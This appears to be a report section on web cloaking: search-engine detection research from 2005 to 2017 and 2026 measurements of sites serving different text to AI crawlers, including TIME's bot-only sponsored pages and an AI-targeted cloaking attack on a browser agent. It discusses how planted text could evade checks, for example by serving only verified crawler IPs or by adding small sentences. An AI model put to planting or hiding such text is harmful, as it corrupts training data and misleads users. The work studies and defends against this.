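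The 2005 and 2006 experiments also could not detect cloaking based on IP addresses. The researchers used Googlebot's name but not its addresses, so any site that checked addresses would have treated all their visits alike. They acknowledge that their counts are therefore lower bounds. A search engine can use the copy its real crawler received, but it must also make its browser fetch pass for an ordinary visit.

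### Cloaking follows the money

Search engines also had to choose which pages to check. Spammers cloak to earn money, so cloaking should be more common among the results for searches that lead to sales. Chellapilla and Chickering tested this with data from Microsoft's search engine in *Improving Cloaking Detection Using Search Query Popularity and Monetizability* (2006).

Their full paper, in the *Proceedings of the Second International Workshop on Adversarial Information Retrieval* (AIRWeb, 2006), starts from two lists of 5,000 queries. One list held the most popular queries of a month, and the other held those that brought in the most advertising revenue in a day. Only 826 queries were on both. For each query, the researchers collected the top 200 results from Google, MSN Search and Ask.com.

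They avoided most of the extra downloads by stopping as soon as two copies of a page matched. They fetched each page once under the name of Microsoft's crawler and once as Internet Explorer. For 70–75% of pages, the two files were identical. Another 13.5% became identical once the code was stripped out, and in 0.5% both copies contained the same words the same number of times. Only the remaining 12% or so needed a second pair of fetches, which brought the average to about 2.1 downloads per page.

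For each pair of copies they calculated a distance $D$, the proportion of words that the two did not have in common. Unlike Wu and Davison in 2005, they counted repeated words and allowed for the length of the page, so that long pages would not look suspicious merely for being long. The score for a page was

$$S=\frac{\min\{D(C_1,B_1),\,D(C_2,B_2)\}}{\max\{D(C_1,C_2),\,D(B_1,B_2)\}}$$

This score is the smaller crawler–browser difference divided by the larger churn measurement. With the distances used earlier, a page with churn of 0.08 would score 1.25 if its crawler–browser difference were 0.10, and 9 if it were 0.72. Chellapilla and Chickering then labelled 2,000 of the varying pages from each list by hand to find the best cut-off.

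| | Popular queries | High-revenue queries |
|---|---|---|
| Different pages collected | 1.49 million | 1.28 million |
| Still suspect after the comparisons | 8.2% | 9.8% |
| Suspect pages that were spam | 73.1% | 98.5% |
| Estimated share of cloaking spam | 6.0% | 9.7% |

The best cut-off was zero, which meant treating every page that reached the last stage with a positive score as cloaking spam, even if its churn was larger than its crawler–browser difference. This makes the 6% and 10% figures less reliable than they look. The labels recorded whether a page was spam, so a spam page full of rotating links could be counted as cloaking without treating crawlers differently. The gap between the lists also comes mostly from the labels, since the shares of suspect pages were fairly close. The figures are better evidence that changeable pages in lucrative search results were nearly all spam than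 that a tenth of those results were cloaked.

The spam was also concentrated in a few queries. On average, the 100 worst queries in a list had ten times as many cloaked results as the other 4,900. A search engine could therefore find a lot of cloaking by checking the results for those queries first.

A corpus builder could use the same principle but would need a different list of queries. A manufacturer would probably plant text about things people buy, but a government trying to justify a war would choose a subject that brings in little advertising revenue. Search rank is also a poor guide, because a spammer needs a page to appear near the top of the results, while someone planting text for a model only needs a crawler to collect it. Checks for planted text would have to start from subjects where someone would gain by changing a model's answers, and include obscure pages as well as popular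 ones.

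## How search engines disguised their checks, and what cloakers did in reply

Changing the User-Agent string does not disguise a crawler from a server that checks anything else. If a search engine's crawler poses as a browser but visits from its own IP addresses, the server may send it the crawler's page again, so the two copies match and the site passes. If the visit does not seem to come from a search result, the server may return an error message instead of the scam. Search engines and researchers therefore had to imitate more of what a real visitor does.

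### Arriving from a search result

Some spam sites showed the scam only to people who had clicked on a search result. *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking* (2006), by Wang and Ma of Microsoft Research, describes what these sites showed everyone else. Some pretended that the page did not exist, or that its host had already deleted it for abuse. Others redirected visitors to Google or MSN, which automatic scanners treated as safe. A few led to an apparent spam-reporting site that asked for the visitor's name and email address. Wang and Ma concluded that this site was fake.

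The simplest spam sites checked the Referer header. An investigator could pass this check by searching for the page's exact address and clicking on the result, so some spammers began to turn away visitors whose search looked like an investigator's. Investigators could also forge the header, which worked on every such server that Wang and Ma's test program tried. Other spammers put the check into a script that ran in the visitor's browser and read the browser's own record of the previous page. But anyone could read the script, so some spammers had the script send the information to their own server, which made the decision out of sight.

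Wang and Ma used one method against all these tricks. Their scanner guessed from a page's address which search words the spammer was targeting, ran that search, inserted a link to the suspect page into the results and clicked it. The visit then came from an actual search page, so it passed whichever check the spammer used.

The scanner also visited each page directly and compared the outside domains each visit led to. One spam page on a university's website led to three outside domains after a search click, but only one after a direct visit. Honest sites rarely change their pages according to how a visitor arrived, so a difference that persisted over several scans was good evidence of spam. Most false alarms came from rotating adverts and destinations. Wang and Ma reduced them by repeating the scans and usually comparing only the last domain reached.

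In one of eight case studies, human experts had found 736 spam pages among the top ten results for hundreds of searches. The scanner flagged 53 of these, a repeat scan removed two, and one of the remaining 51 was a false alarm. At least 50 of the spam pages, or 6.8%, therefore used this kind of cloaking.

Five more cases started from a single suspicious page and scanned the sites hosted on neighbouring IP addresses. Between 33% and 99% of the pages scanned in each neighbourhood were cloaked. These 11,973 cloaked pages concealed 241 final destinations. Another case covered 825 pages on one site, all of them cloaked. That site also generated pages on request. When the researchers requested an invented address containing the words "garbage in garbage out", it returned adverts matching those words, but only to a visitor from a search page.

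The remaining case began with a page that installed malware. Of 118 domains hosted nearby, 90 were cloaked and hid three malicious domains. By mid-November 2006, the operators had switched to three new domains on the same two IP addresses.

The high percentages describe spam-heavy parts of the web, not the web as a whole, but they show how one discovery could lead to thousands of others. Comparing a visit from a search page with a visit to the typed address would miss crawler-only text, because a seeder has no reason to treat the two visitors differently and would show both the ordinary page.

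### What Microsoft and Google have disclosed

Microsoft has said more than any other search company about a disguised crawl of its own. In 2007, site owners noticed visitors from Microsoft's IP addresses that didn't identify themselves as a crawler and seemed to have clicked on search results. According to Search Engine Land's *Microsoft Reports That Issues With Their Live Search Cloaking Detection System*, a Microsoft employee confirmed in September that this was a "quality check". The company later said it was comparing the pages these visitors received with those served to MSNbot, its declared crawler.

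Search Engine People's *msnlive ponies up about the referrer spam* asked why Microsoft could not check the copies of pages it had already stored. Microsoft replied that the stored copy of a spammer's page "would only show us what it showed MSNbot".

The disguise caused trouble for honest sites. The program downloaded adverts, so advertising reports counted it as a person. It also put heavy loads on some sites and filled their logs with unrelated search terms. Microsoft asked owners not to block it and warned that doing so could keep a site out of the search index. It then promised fixes, but Search Engine Land's *Bing Continues With Fake Referrers* lists new complaints as late as August 2009.

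The visits imitating search clicks still came from Microsoft's own addresses. A webmaster quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Live Search's Strange Spam-Like Referrals Are Official Tests* pointed out that anyone who could spot the visits could cloak against them, and said his own software had quarantined the address range long before. Microsoft told Search Engine Land that it had measured a significant decrease in spam since that autumn's update, but it gave no figure and did not say how much of the decrease was due to the cloaking check.

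Google has disclosed less about its checks. In *A quick word about cloaking*, Google engineer Matt Cutts describes a manual check he made after a blogger complained about a webmasters' forum that showed searchers a registration page. Cutts searched for the words in the complaint, clicked the top result and confirmed that he now got the page Googlebot had seen. In its public account of how it fights spam, Google says that automated systems catch the vast majority and a team of people reviews the rest, but it does not say which addresses or browsers the automated checks use.

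Most of what is known about better disguises therefore comes from published research, some of it closely tied to the search companies. Wang and Ma used their scanner to help defend a major search engine, and five of the six people behind the 2016 study of cloaking packages worked at Google. That doesn't mean either company adopted the published system for its routine checks.

### Dagger's five months of search results

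University researchers built Dagger, the system Wang and colleagues used to find the antivirus scam of 2011. From 1 March to 1 August of that year, it processed more than 47 million search results from Google, Yahoo and Bing.

Dagger used two sets of search terms. The trending set came from Google Hot Searches, Alexa and Twitter, plus related phrases from Google's autocomplete. It had 440 entries in each four-hour period, many of them duplicates. The other set had 230 drug-related terms. The researchers had collected 74 of these by hand, mostly from online pharmacies, and the other 156 were autocomplete suggestions. Dagger fetched the top 100 results for each term, every four hours for trending terms and once a day for drug terms.

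It visited each result three times. On the first visit it posed as Internet Explorer arriving from the search results, and on the second as Googlebot. The third was a direct visit as an ordinary browser, which showed what a site's owner would probably see. Dagger then narrowed down the pages in four steps:

1. Discard pages that returned an error to either the searcher or the supposed crawler, about 4% of the total.
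2. Discard pages whose searcher and crawler copies were nearly identical when compared by shingles. Nearly 90% of pages were.
3. Compare the searcher's copy with the snippet in the search results, and discard the page if enough of the snippet appeared in it. This removed 56% of the remaining pages.
4. Compare the arrangement of HTML tags in the two copies, since a blog's text changes daily but its layout seldom does. Flag the page as cloaked if the layouts differed substantially.

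Dagger could only imitate Googlebot, and a server that checked IP addresses could detect the imitation. The snippet was valuable because it contained a few lines of the page that the search engine's real crawler had received.

Wang and colleagues argued that Dagger could detect IP cloaking even without a Google address, because the scammer has to show the scam to someone who arrives from a search. Whatever the server sends to a fake Googlebot, whether a harmless front page or the keyword page, will differ from the scam. To test this, they revisited 20,000 cloaked pages through Google Translate, which fetches pages from Google's addresses. More than half of the pages used reverse DNS to recognise Google, and Dagger had detected every one. But the sample seems to have come from pages Dagger had already flagged, in which case the test could not reveal any that Dagger had missed.

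The argument also fails for text sent only to verified crawlers. Dagger's fake Googlebot and its fake searcher would get the same page, so the second step would discard it. Detecting the text would require a copy of the page from the real crawler. The snippet helped because it came from such a copy.

The researchers checked samples of flagged results by hand and found that 29 of 317 from Google and 9 of 75 from Yahoo were benign. These pages sent different material to different visitors, but without apparent deception. The table shows the average share of results that Dagger flagged, and how many of those had left the top 100 two days later. The shares for trending terms cover the period up to 4 May.

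| | Google | Yahoo | Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trending terms: results cloaked | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.25% |
| Drug-related terms: results cloaked | 9.4% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| Trending terms: cloaked results gone in two days | 45% | 25% | not reported |
| Drug-related terms: cloaked results gone in two days | 30% | 10% | not reported |

Cloaking rates varied widely between terms. For "viagra 50mg canada", 61% of Google's results were cloaked, compared with 7% for the median drug-related term. Autocomplete phrases led to 3.5 times as many cloaked results on Google as the trending searches they came from, probably because fewer sites compete for longer phrases. Bing's figures may be low more because spammers weren't interested in it than because its defences were better, since large groups of spam pages that appeared in Google and Yahoo were missing from Bing.

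Cloaked results for trending terms dropped out of Google's top 100 faster than search results in general. Nearly 40% left within a day and another 25% over the next six days, compared with 20% and 15% of all results. The extra losses suggest that Google was removing or demoting cloaked pages, although some may have dropped because their ranking tricks had stopped working. Still, most cloaked results stayed up for at least 12 hours, which Wang and colleagues thought was probably long enough for the scams to be profitable.

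The cloaked pages lasted longer than their rankings. More than 80% were still cloaked after a week, whether or not they still appeared in search results. Many were on hacked sites whose owners saw the normal pages when they visited directly. Removing a page from search results does not clean up the site, so another crawler could keep collecting the cloaked version.

### Real browsers and eleven kinds of visitor

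Dagger did not run JavaScript, because waiting for scripts would have slowed it down unpredictably. So it could not follow redirects inside the browser, and it could miss sites that tested browsers thoroughly, though the researchers found only a handful of those. Invernizzi and colleagues used real copies of Chrome for most of their visits and designed their system around the checks they had found in the cloaking packages.

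The researchers visited each page under 11 profiles. Three used Googlebot's name and came from Google's own network, which the project had permission to use. Six came from cloud addresses and varied the client (a simple fetcher, desktop browser or mobile browser) and the referring page. The last two imitated ordinary people, one with a desktop browser on the researchers' home connections and the other with a mobile browser on prepaid AT&T and Verizon plans.

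To pass checks on search words, the system first fetched a page as Googlebot and picked out its three most frequent words. Spammers stuff pages with the terms they want to rank for, so these were usually the words a real searcher would have typed. The browser included them when it clicked through from a Google search page. On the suspect page, it waited a few seconds and clicked on the largest element, in case the site hid the scam behind another click.

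Each profile visited each page three times, for a total of 33 visits per page and more than seven million across the study. The repeat visits measured how much a page changed between visits by the same profile. For every pair of profiles, the software compared the text, code, images, screenshots, network requests and apparent topics of the pages they received. A classifier then used these comparisons to separate deceptive cloaking from harmless differences, such as a layout made for phones.

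The researchers trained and tested the classifier on 94,946 labelled addresses. Of these, 75,079 came from a list of the million most popular sites, which they assumed to be honest, and 19,867 were shops selling counterfeit luxury goods. The classifier labelled 95.5% of them correctly, but calling every page honest would have scored 79%. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the honest pages and missed 18% of the counterfeit shops. Some of those shops had closed or did not cloak at all, so the real miss rate was probably lower.

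They then ran the system on 135,577 unlabelled addresses linked to high-risk search terms and adverts. It flagged 11.7% of the top 100 search results for luxury brands and 4.9% of the ads for weight-loss products and popular mobile apps. If the error rates from the labelled set carried over, the true shares would be about 13% and 5%. These figures cover subjects that scammers favour, and they did not test whether Google later caught the same pages.

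Among the flagged ads, 61% changed the page itself instead of redirecting the visitor, compared with 22% of the flagged search results. A seeder who adds a paragraph would also change the page itself, so a check for redirects alone would miss the addition.

To find which profiles mattered most, the researchers removed them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal raised false alarms least. They could do without the browser on a phone network, but cutting further doubled the share of cloaked pages that the system missed. False alarms stayed fairly low down to a minimum of Googlebot, a desktop browser and a mobile browser, visiting from Google's and cloud addresses. Simplifying the system any further doubled them. Home connections were therefore useful but not part of that minimum. That may have been because few cloakers blocked every cloud address, since many cloaking packages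 relied on a subscription list aimed at search engines.

### Comparisons on users' own computers

Some designs get a copy of the page from a real person's browser, because real people are the hardest visitors to imitate. Marc Najork's patent *System and method for identifying cloaked web servers* (US 6,910,077, filed in 2002 and granted in 2005) describes a browser toolbar that works with a search engine. The search engine puts a hidden address in a page of search results. The toolbar fetches the page at that address from the user's computer, reduces it to a short list of features and sends the list back. The search engine then uses its crawler to fetch the same page and compares the two lists. In one example, each list has eight features, and the pages count as very similar if at least six match.

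The toolbar could fetch pages that the user never asked for, even ones unrelated to their search. A cloaking server would see an ordinary person's browser and IP address, with nothing to mark the visit as a check. In 2011, Wang and colleagues had seen no sign that anyone was using this kind of method.

Duan, Wang and Lee (2017), in *Cloaker Catcher*, criticise the patented method for raising too many false alarms on pages that change often. They also reversed the flow of data, so that the comparison happens in the user's browser. Their server fetches a page as a crawler once an hour for five hours, then summarises the copies, including how much they vary, in a compact model. When a person clicks on a search result or ad, a browser extension downloads the model and compares it with the page the person received. That page, which might contain a name or a card number, never leaves the person's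 computer, although the server does learn its address in the version they built.

The model uses simhash, which condenses a page's words and short phrases into 64 bits, so that similar pages differ in only a few bits. A second simhash covers the HTML tags. Duan and colleagues tested the system on 6,503 labelled pages, 1,195 of them cloaked. It detected 97.1% of the cloaked pages and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the others.

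They achieved this partly by allowing for consistent harmless differences, such as adverts that only people see. The allowance for text was 15 of the 64 bits, on top of the page's normal variation. By a rough calculation, adding a 12-word sentence to a 600-word page would change about three bits. Cloaker Catcher was good at finding scam pages that had replaced completely different content, but it would not detect a seeder's extra sentence.

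The researchers also measured how common cloaking was on Google. For terms that scammers tend to abuse, they found it in 2% of search results and 0.32% of ads. For popular terms, they found it in 0.36% of results and 0.07% of ads. They ran this survey with automated browsers, without using Google's addresses or real users' computers. They may therefore have missed sites that cloak by address, so the low figures don't show that cloaking had declined since 2011.

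Invernizzi and colleagues proposed two further designs. A search engine could attach a digest of the crawler's copy of the page to each search result, so that the user's browser could warn of a mismatch. Or browsers could send anonymous digests to the search engine, which would fetch the page again before acting. They noted that news pages change faster than crawlers return, that digests could leak private content, and that someone could send false reports to get a rival removed.

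### Removal, penalties and the BMW case

A search engine's main sanction against a site it catches is to take away the visitors the site was trying to attract. In early February 2006, Google removed BMW's German website from its index. Cutts explained in *Ramping up on international webspam* that search engines received one page at an address for new cars, while a person's browser immediately ran a script that led to a completely different page. Google would probably want to know who had created the pages, and be assured that they would not return, before it readmitted the site.

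BMW did not consider its pages manipulative. According to The Irish Times' *Google removes BMW from results*, the company said they only took people to relevant material, such as used-car listings for someone searching for a used car. Search Engine Watch's *Google Bans BMW Germany, Ricoh Germany* (2006) reports that BMW also complained that Google had announced the removal without speaking to it first. The case is usually described as cloaking, but the server may have sent the same file to everyone and left the script to redirect visitors. Google now lists such "sneaky redirects" separately from cloaking.

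Under Google's current policy, a site caught by automated systems or human reviewers may rank lower or disappear from the results. If it keeps trying to get around the rules, Google may remove more of the site or exclude it from features such as Top Stories. Penalties from reviewers can also affect whether a site may advertise, according to PPC Land's *Google sets June 15 deadline to stop hijacking users back button*. Google added a mention of AI-generated answers to these policies on 15 May 2026, which PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes as a clarification that created no new rules.

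All of these penalties depend on the site's owner wanting something from Google. They would worry a shop or a newspaper that hosted planted text, but a seeder who built a site only for training crawlers might not care whether it appeared in search results.

### How cloakers adapted, and what each disguise cost

*Juice*, by Wang, Savage and Voelker, traces changes in the software that one group of spammers installed on hacked websites. The researchers obtained the software and most of its earlier versions. In August 2010 it recognised search crawlers by their User-Agent strings. By late September, part of it used reverse DNS to identify Googlebot, and in October the spammers limited each visitor to one redirect a day. A year later they changed how the software recognised people coming from Google, because Google had changed what it revealed about referring pages.

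The group controlled fewer than a thousand hacked sites at any time, but it appears to have been the main source of spam in Google's trending results between April and June 2011. It kept control of individual sites for months, and most of the changes it made were small. The researchers took the network's stability as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on it.

More thorough disguises required far more resources. In 2006, Chellapilla and Chickering changed only the visitor's name and needed about 2.1 downloads per page. Ten years later, the 11-profile system made 33 visits per page, most of them with a full browser, and needed access to Google's network, home connections and phone plans. Checking ads is also expensive, because a pretend customer's click can cost the advertiser more than $100, as Duan and colleagues note. Microsoft's disguise, which took fewer resources, created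 extra traffic for site owners and distorted their statistics.

Much of this money went on making the checks look like visits from customers. A comparison crawl looking for crawler-only text has less need of a convincing shopper than of a genuine copy of what the crawler received. If the crawler's operator has kept that copy, the second visit only has to avoid being recognised as the same crawler. An unlisted IP address and a browser's user-agent might be enough, at least until seeders started sending the planted text to some ordinary-looking visitors as well. Even that modest disguise would need regular testing. Invernizzi and colleagues advised anyone relying on their minimum set of profiles to repeat the evaluation routinely, since a set that worked against the cloaking of 2016 could fail once better techniques spread.

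## What websites serve to AI crawlers today

In the published experiments on search cloaking, which date from 2005 to 2017, researchers posed as search crawlers. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues posed as AI crawlers. Their system, PARALLAX, fetches the same page many times within a minute or two, identifying itself by a different name each time, and compares the copies. Two months earlier, software developers had documented that TIME, the American news magazine, sent AI crawlers advertisements that never appeared in its readers' browsers.

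### Sixteen names for the same visitor

PARALLAX visits each page under 16 identities, with an ordinary Chrome browser as the reference. Eight identities use the names of AI programs: the training crawlers GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot, the AI search crawlers OAI-SearchBot and PerplexityBot, and the on-demand fetchers ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and Perplexity-User. Googlebot and Bingbot allow comparison with older kinds of cloaking. Firefox, an automated version of Chrome, a common Python library and an invented research bot show how sites treat browsers and bots in general. The last identity is a Chrome browser that requests the page in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links.

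In the main sweep, all visits came from one university network, and the software imitated the way Chrome opens a connection. Apart from the Markdown request, the identities differed only in the User-Agent string, so a site that consistently treated "GPTBot" differently from Chrome was reacting to the name.

The software fetched each page as Chrome first and last, with the other 15 identities in random order in between. It also slipped in a third Chrome fetch at a random point, which made 18 requests in all. The first and last Chrome copies measure churn. Call them $r_1$ and $r_2$, and let $p$ be the copy that the site sent to the identity being tested. The distance $\delta$ between two copies is one minus the Jaccard similarity of their five-word shingles. The page's displacement is then

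$$\Delta=\min\{\delta(r_1,p),\,\delta(r_2,p)\}-\delta(r_1,r_2)$$

Displacement is the distance from the tested copy to the more similar Chrome copy, minus the distance between the two Chrome copies. Using the smaller distance avoids penalising a site that updated the page between fetches. If the Chrome copies are 0.08 apart, and GPTBot's copy is 0.15 from the first and 0.11 from the second, the displacement is 0.03. In the main sweep, PARALLAX flagged any page with a displacement above 0.05, so it would not flag this page on that measure.

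A second score, the excess, measures added text and can be enough to flag a page by itself. It is the number of words in sentences that appear in neither Chrome copy, minus an estimate of how many words churn would add. It includes text that a browser doesn't normally display, such as comments in the page's code. A 12-word sentence added to a 600-word page changes the shingle distance by only about 0.03, which is too little to be detected by displacement. The excess would be 12 words, which is above the threshold of 8 for stable pages. On changeable pages the threshold rose to as much as 16, so the sentence could go undetected.

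Chen and colleagues used the third Chrome fetch to set these thresholds. If a site treats GPTBot like any browser, GPTBot's copy should score in the same range as this extra Chrome copy. Using half of the sites, they chose thresholds that would flag the extra copy on no more than 1% of sites. On the other half, these thresholds wrongly flagged the extra copy on 0.9% of sites, compared with 7.2% without any allowance for churn.

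To measure how much PARALLAX would miss, the researchers built 1,480 test pages from 40 real articles. Some pages were the same for every visitor. On the rest, the server removed, replaced or added text only for visitors that identified themselves as AI bots, changing anything from a few words to most of the page. PARALLAX caught 97% of the changes and flagged none of the unmodified pages. Displacement alone would have caught 25% and excess alone 89%. PARALLAX caught only 42% of small deletions. A seeder could exploit this by cutting an inconvenient caveat from the crawler's copy, but would more often want to add text.

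### Many refusals, few altered pages

Chen and colleagues started from the 10,000 most popular domains on a list dated 18 October 2026. Many dropped out because they were not ordinary websites, blocked even Chrome, or were national versions of one site, which left 4,705 sites. PARALLAX fetched the homepage and up to two other pages from each. The table shows how those sites treated some of the names.

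| Name sent | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered a page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (the third fetch) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| CCBot | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |

Refusal was by far the most common special treatment. Most refusals were standard "forbidden" responses, and about 4% of those sent to AI crawler names were demands for payment. A refusal doesn't mislead the crawler's operator, who can see that no page arrived.

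Cloudflare and Akamai, intermediaries that deliver and protect pages for other companies, handled 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Sites behind Akamai often refused the unknown research bot as well (32%), which suggests that they block bots in general. Sites behind Cloudflare almost never refused it (0.9%), but 27% of them refused ChatGPT-User, so their rules probably target AI bots by name.

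In a sample of 2,047 less popular sites, ranked between 10,000 and one million, 20–22% refused the training crawlers GPTBot, ClaudeBot or CCBot, while only 8–11% refused the on-demand fetchers. A site's robots.txt file is a poor guide to whether it refuses these crawlers. Only 13% of the popular sites disallowed the training crawlers in robots.txt.

Altered pages were much rarer, and most had little to do with AI. The unknown research bot received them on 2.9% of sites, only 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points below the training crawlers, and Googlebot received them more often than any AI bot did. Many sites send a shorter or plainer page to anything that isn't a browser. Others use dynamic rendering for AI crawlers. In a smaller sample tested from a home internet connection, the training crawlers received altered homepages on 2.3–2.8% of sites, and the unknown bot on 1.6%.

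When Chen and colleagues fetched the flagged pages again four or five days later, 90% of the alterations for AI names recurred. Of the 41 pages that the third Chrome fetch had flagged by chance, only five differed again.

Added text is the alteration that matters most for planting. It was at most 0.7 percentage points more common for AI names than for the unknown bot, a difference of about 33 of the 4,705 sites. Among the additions that only AI names received, a language model flagged text on 177 sites that seemed to be sponsored or meant for AI systems. Most of it was block notices and sign-in prompts. After reading the passages, the researchers found four sites that addressed AI systems in text that browsers never received.

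Two of the four sites sent documentation written for AI coding tools, and another added a preamble for AI readers to the start of its documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, answered every request made under an AI bot's name with a page containing a bank's sponsored text. The researchers matched this case to the published reports about TIME.

The search found only four sites out of 4,705, but it looked for text that mentioned AI, gave it instructions or carried advertising, and a seeder's paragraph needn't do any of these. The language model could have classed a plain sentence about how safe a car is, served only to GPTBot, as ordinary variation, and the researchers might then never have read it. Still, the small number of unexplained additions makes widespread planting on popular sites unlikely, at least by anyone who identified crawlers by name alone. It is weaker evidence about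 obscure sites, where a seeder has more freedom.

### The pages reserved for genuine crawlers

PARALLAX could identify itself as GPTBot but could not send requests from OpenAI's IP addresses. To see how much this mattered, Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude open 326 URLs with its web-fetching tool. A test on their own server confirmed that the tool's requests used the name Claude-User and came from Anthropic's published IP range.

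Of these pages, 180 belonged to sites that had refused the researchers' imitation of Claude-User. The genuine fetcher received 77% of them. It declined to fetch another 14%, for example because of robots.txt, and the sites blocked only 2%. Among 60 pages that the imitation had received normally, the genuine fetcher received 95%. Many sites were evidently refusing the imitation but would have served the genuine fetcher. PARALLAX's refusal rates are therefore upper bounds for this fetcher. They may also be too high for genuine training crawlers, although nobody has tested that in the same way.

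For planted text, the error is in the opposite direction, an undercount. A server that can tell the real Claude-User from an imitation can also send a special page only to the real one. If a seeder did this using GPTBot's published IP addresses, PARALLAX would receive the ordinary page whichever crawler it claimed to be, and would report no difference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their counts of altered pages are lower bounds for this reason.

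A quarter of the sites in the sample refused a forged GPTBot, including many of those best equipped to check identities. A refused visit returns no article to compare, so what these sites send to OpenAI's own machines is also unknown.

Asking a chatbot to open a page shows only what on-demand fetchers receive. Outsiders can't send GPTBot or ClaudeBot to a chosen page and inspect the copy it collects. CCBot is the exception because its archive is public, but PARALLAX didn't compare its browser copies with that archive. The best available measurement therefore indicates that sites rarely change what they send to a visitor that identifies itself as a training crawler, but it provides almost no evidence about text served only to real crawlers.

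### TIME's version for machines

*Time and Axios turn AI prominence into advertising revenue* (Ponsford, 2026) reported that TIME was earning money from an "invisible version" of its website that AI bots could read. The magazine, which didn't keep its plans secret, started converting its pages to Markdown in June 2026 and began putting advertisements in them on 28 July. The first buyers were Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute, which certifies project managers. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* broke the story two days later.

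Mobian, an advertising technology company, writes each ad as a list of questions and answers based on the client's brief, and the client approves it. Mobian then asks AI search engines the same questions and tracks how often the brand appears in the answers, how favourably it is described, and whether the facts are right.

Digiday described the business but not how TIME delivered the ads. Lane worked that out on 3 August by requesting the same pages under different names (*How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, 2026). Schmalbach published a similar test two days later and received most of the credit (*TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, 2026). The Register then reproduced the finding with tools that simulate crawlers, according to MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier*.

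| Name sent | Lane, 3 August | Schmalbach, 5 August |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Normal page | Normal page |
| Googlebot | Normal page | Normal page |
| Bingbot | Normal page | Not reported |
| ClaudeBot, OAI-SearchBot, PerplexityBot | Markdown | Markdown |
| GPTBot, ChatGPT-User | Refused with one program, Markdown with another | Refused |
| CCBot and Meta's crawler | Refused | Not reported |

When Schmalbach requested a health article in Chrome, he received 303,235 bytes. When he requested it as ClaudeBot, he received 13,409. Much of the difference is design and code, which a language model doesn't need. But some pages also included ads for crawlers. TIME's list of the best inventions of 2025 contained questions and answers about Ally Bank when Schmalbach requested it as ClaudeBot, but didn't mention the bank when he loaded it as a person. In the business section, crawlers received a claim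 that certified project managers earn 16% more.

Lane found ads on about a quarter of the pages tested, placed between the headline and the article. On those pages, the ad made up 41–70% of what the crawler received and was often longer than the article. The ads contained questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as which banks offer early direct deposit, with answers that named Ally first.

The row for GPTBot and ChatGPT-User shows how easily such a test can go wrong. When Lane used curl, a common command-line program for fetching pages, TIME refused GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User. Lane inferred that TIME turned away training crawlers and on-demand fetchers and earned money only from AI search. But when Lane made requests under the same names from a Python program, all three received the Markdown page with its ads.

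No difference in the headers explained the change, so Lane concluded by elimination that TIME's network provider looked at how each program opens an encrypted connection. This is part of the program's connection fingerprint, and the provider refused visitors whose fingerprint didn't match the name they gave. "I was measuring curl," Lane wrote. Schmalbach's post reports the same refusals for GPTBot and ChatGPT-User as Lane's first attempt, so they probably had the same cause, although TIME could have changed its rules in between.

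Chen and colleagues guarded against this kind of mistake by repeating some visits with different software. On a smaller set of sites, 24.8% blocked a full Chrome browser identifying itself as GPTBot, close to the figure from the main sweep. Their result for TIME differs from Lane's only on CCBot, which Lane had found blocked in August. In October, the site sent the sponsored page to visits under every AI crawler name they tried, apparently including CCBot. Either TIME had changed its policy or the choice of software had again affected the result. The difference matters because many organisations use CCBot's archive, but a visit imitating CCBot can't show what the real crawler received.

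Lane suspected that TIME spared Googlebot because Google has a long record of removing sites that show its crawler something different. The companies behind the other crawlers in the table had no comparable penalty when the ads began, which fits this explanation. Sparing Googlebot also meant that TIME could not send the ads to Google for training, because Google has no separate training crawler.

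### What the advertisers are paying for

Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, told Digiday that it might be more important to influence an AI agent than a person, because changing what ChatGPT says about a brand could affect everyone who uses the chatbot. TIME's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said in Marketing Brew's *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents* that the aim was to get a brand's facts into the "knowledge layer of the AI". A seeder's aim is similar, though TIME was selling openly to named companies.

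Neither man has shown that the ads reached a model's training data. Goodhart asked ChatGPT and Perplexity to open a TIME page, and according to Digiday both found the ad and repeated information from it. This is good evidence that genuine on-demand fetchers received the text, but only for a page the chatbots had just been told to read. The security vendor SPLX had demonstrated the same weakness in October 2025, using invented people and CVs, in *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025). That test also covered on-demand reading, not training.

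For some articles, TIME sees more visits from AI products than citations in AI answers. In The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026), Howard took this to mean that the AI companies store what they collect and use it later. That may well be true, but a search index or a temporary copy would explain the numbers without any training. So would an incomplete count of citations, which is easy to get because nobody outside the AI companies sees all of their answers.

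### Whether a label is enough

TIME's ads open with a line that labels them as sponsored content and names the advertiser, although no rule required it. Howard argues that this disclosure makes the Markdown page the most transparent way to give a crawler the information. Goodhart says that models answer questions about brands anyway, often wrongly, and that accurate facts from the brand improve the answers.

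Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’*, from 11 August, reports that Perplexity, which licenses TIME's articles, was keeping the ads out of its search index. Perplexity also warned that publishers who use such ads could be trusted less in its rankings, but it wouldn't explain how it defined deception or how the block worked. Howard later told The Media Copilot that TIME had shown Perplexity the two versions side by side and that TIME had not changed its position. He said Perplexity's crawlers were visiting as often as before.

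Rob Derow of Boston Consulting Group had warned in Digiday's first article that AI companies might come to treat the ads as cloaking. Lane called them cloaking and raised a more practical objection, that AI search systems could miss the label. These systems usually split a long page into pieces and retrieve only those that seem relevant. The label was at the top of an ad that could be 20 kilobytes long, so a piece from the middle would include the advertiser's claims and TIME's name but nothing to show that the claims were paid for.

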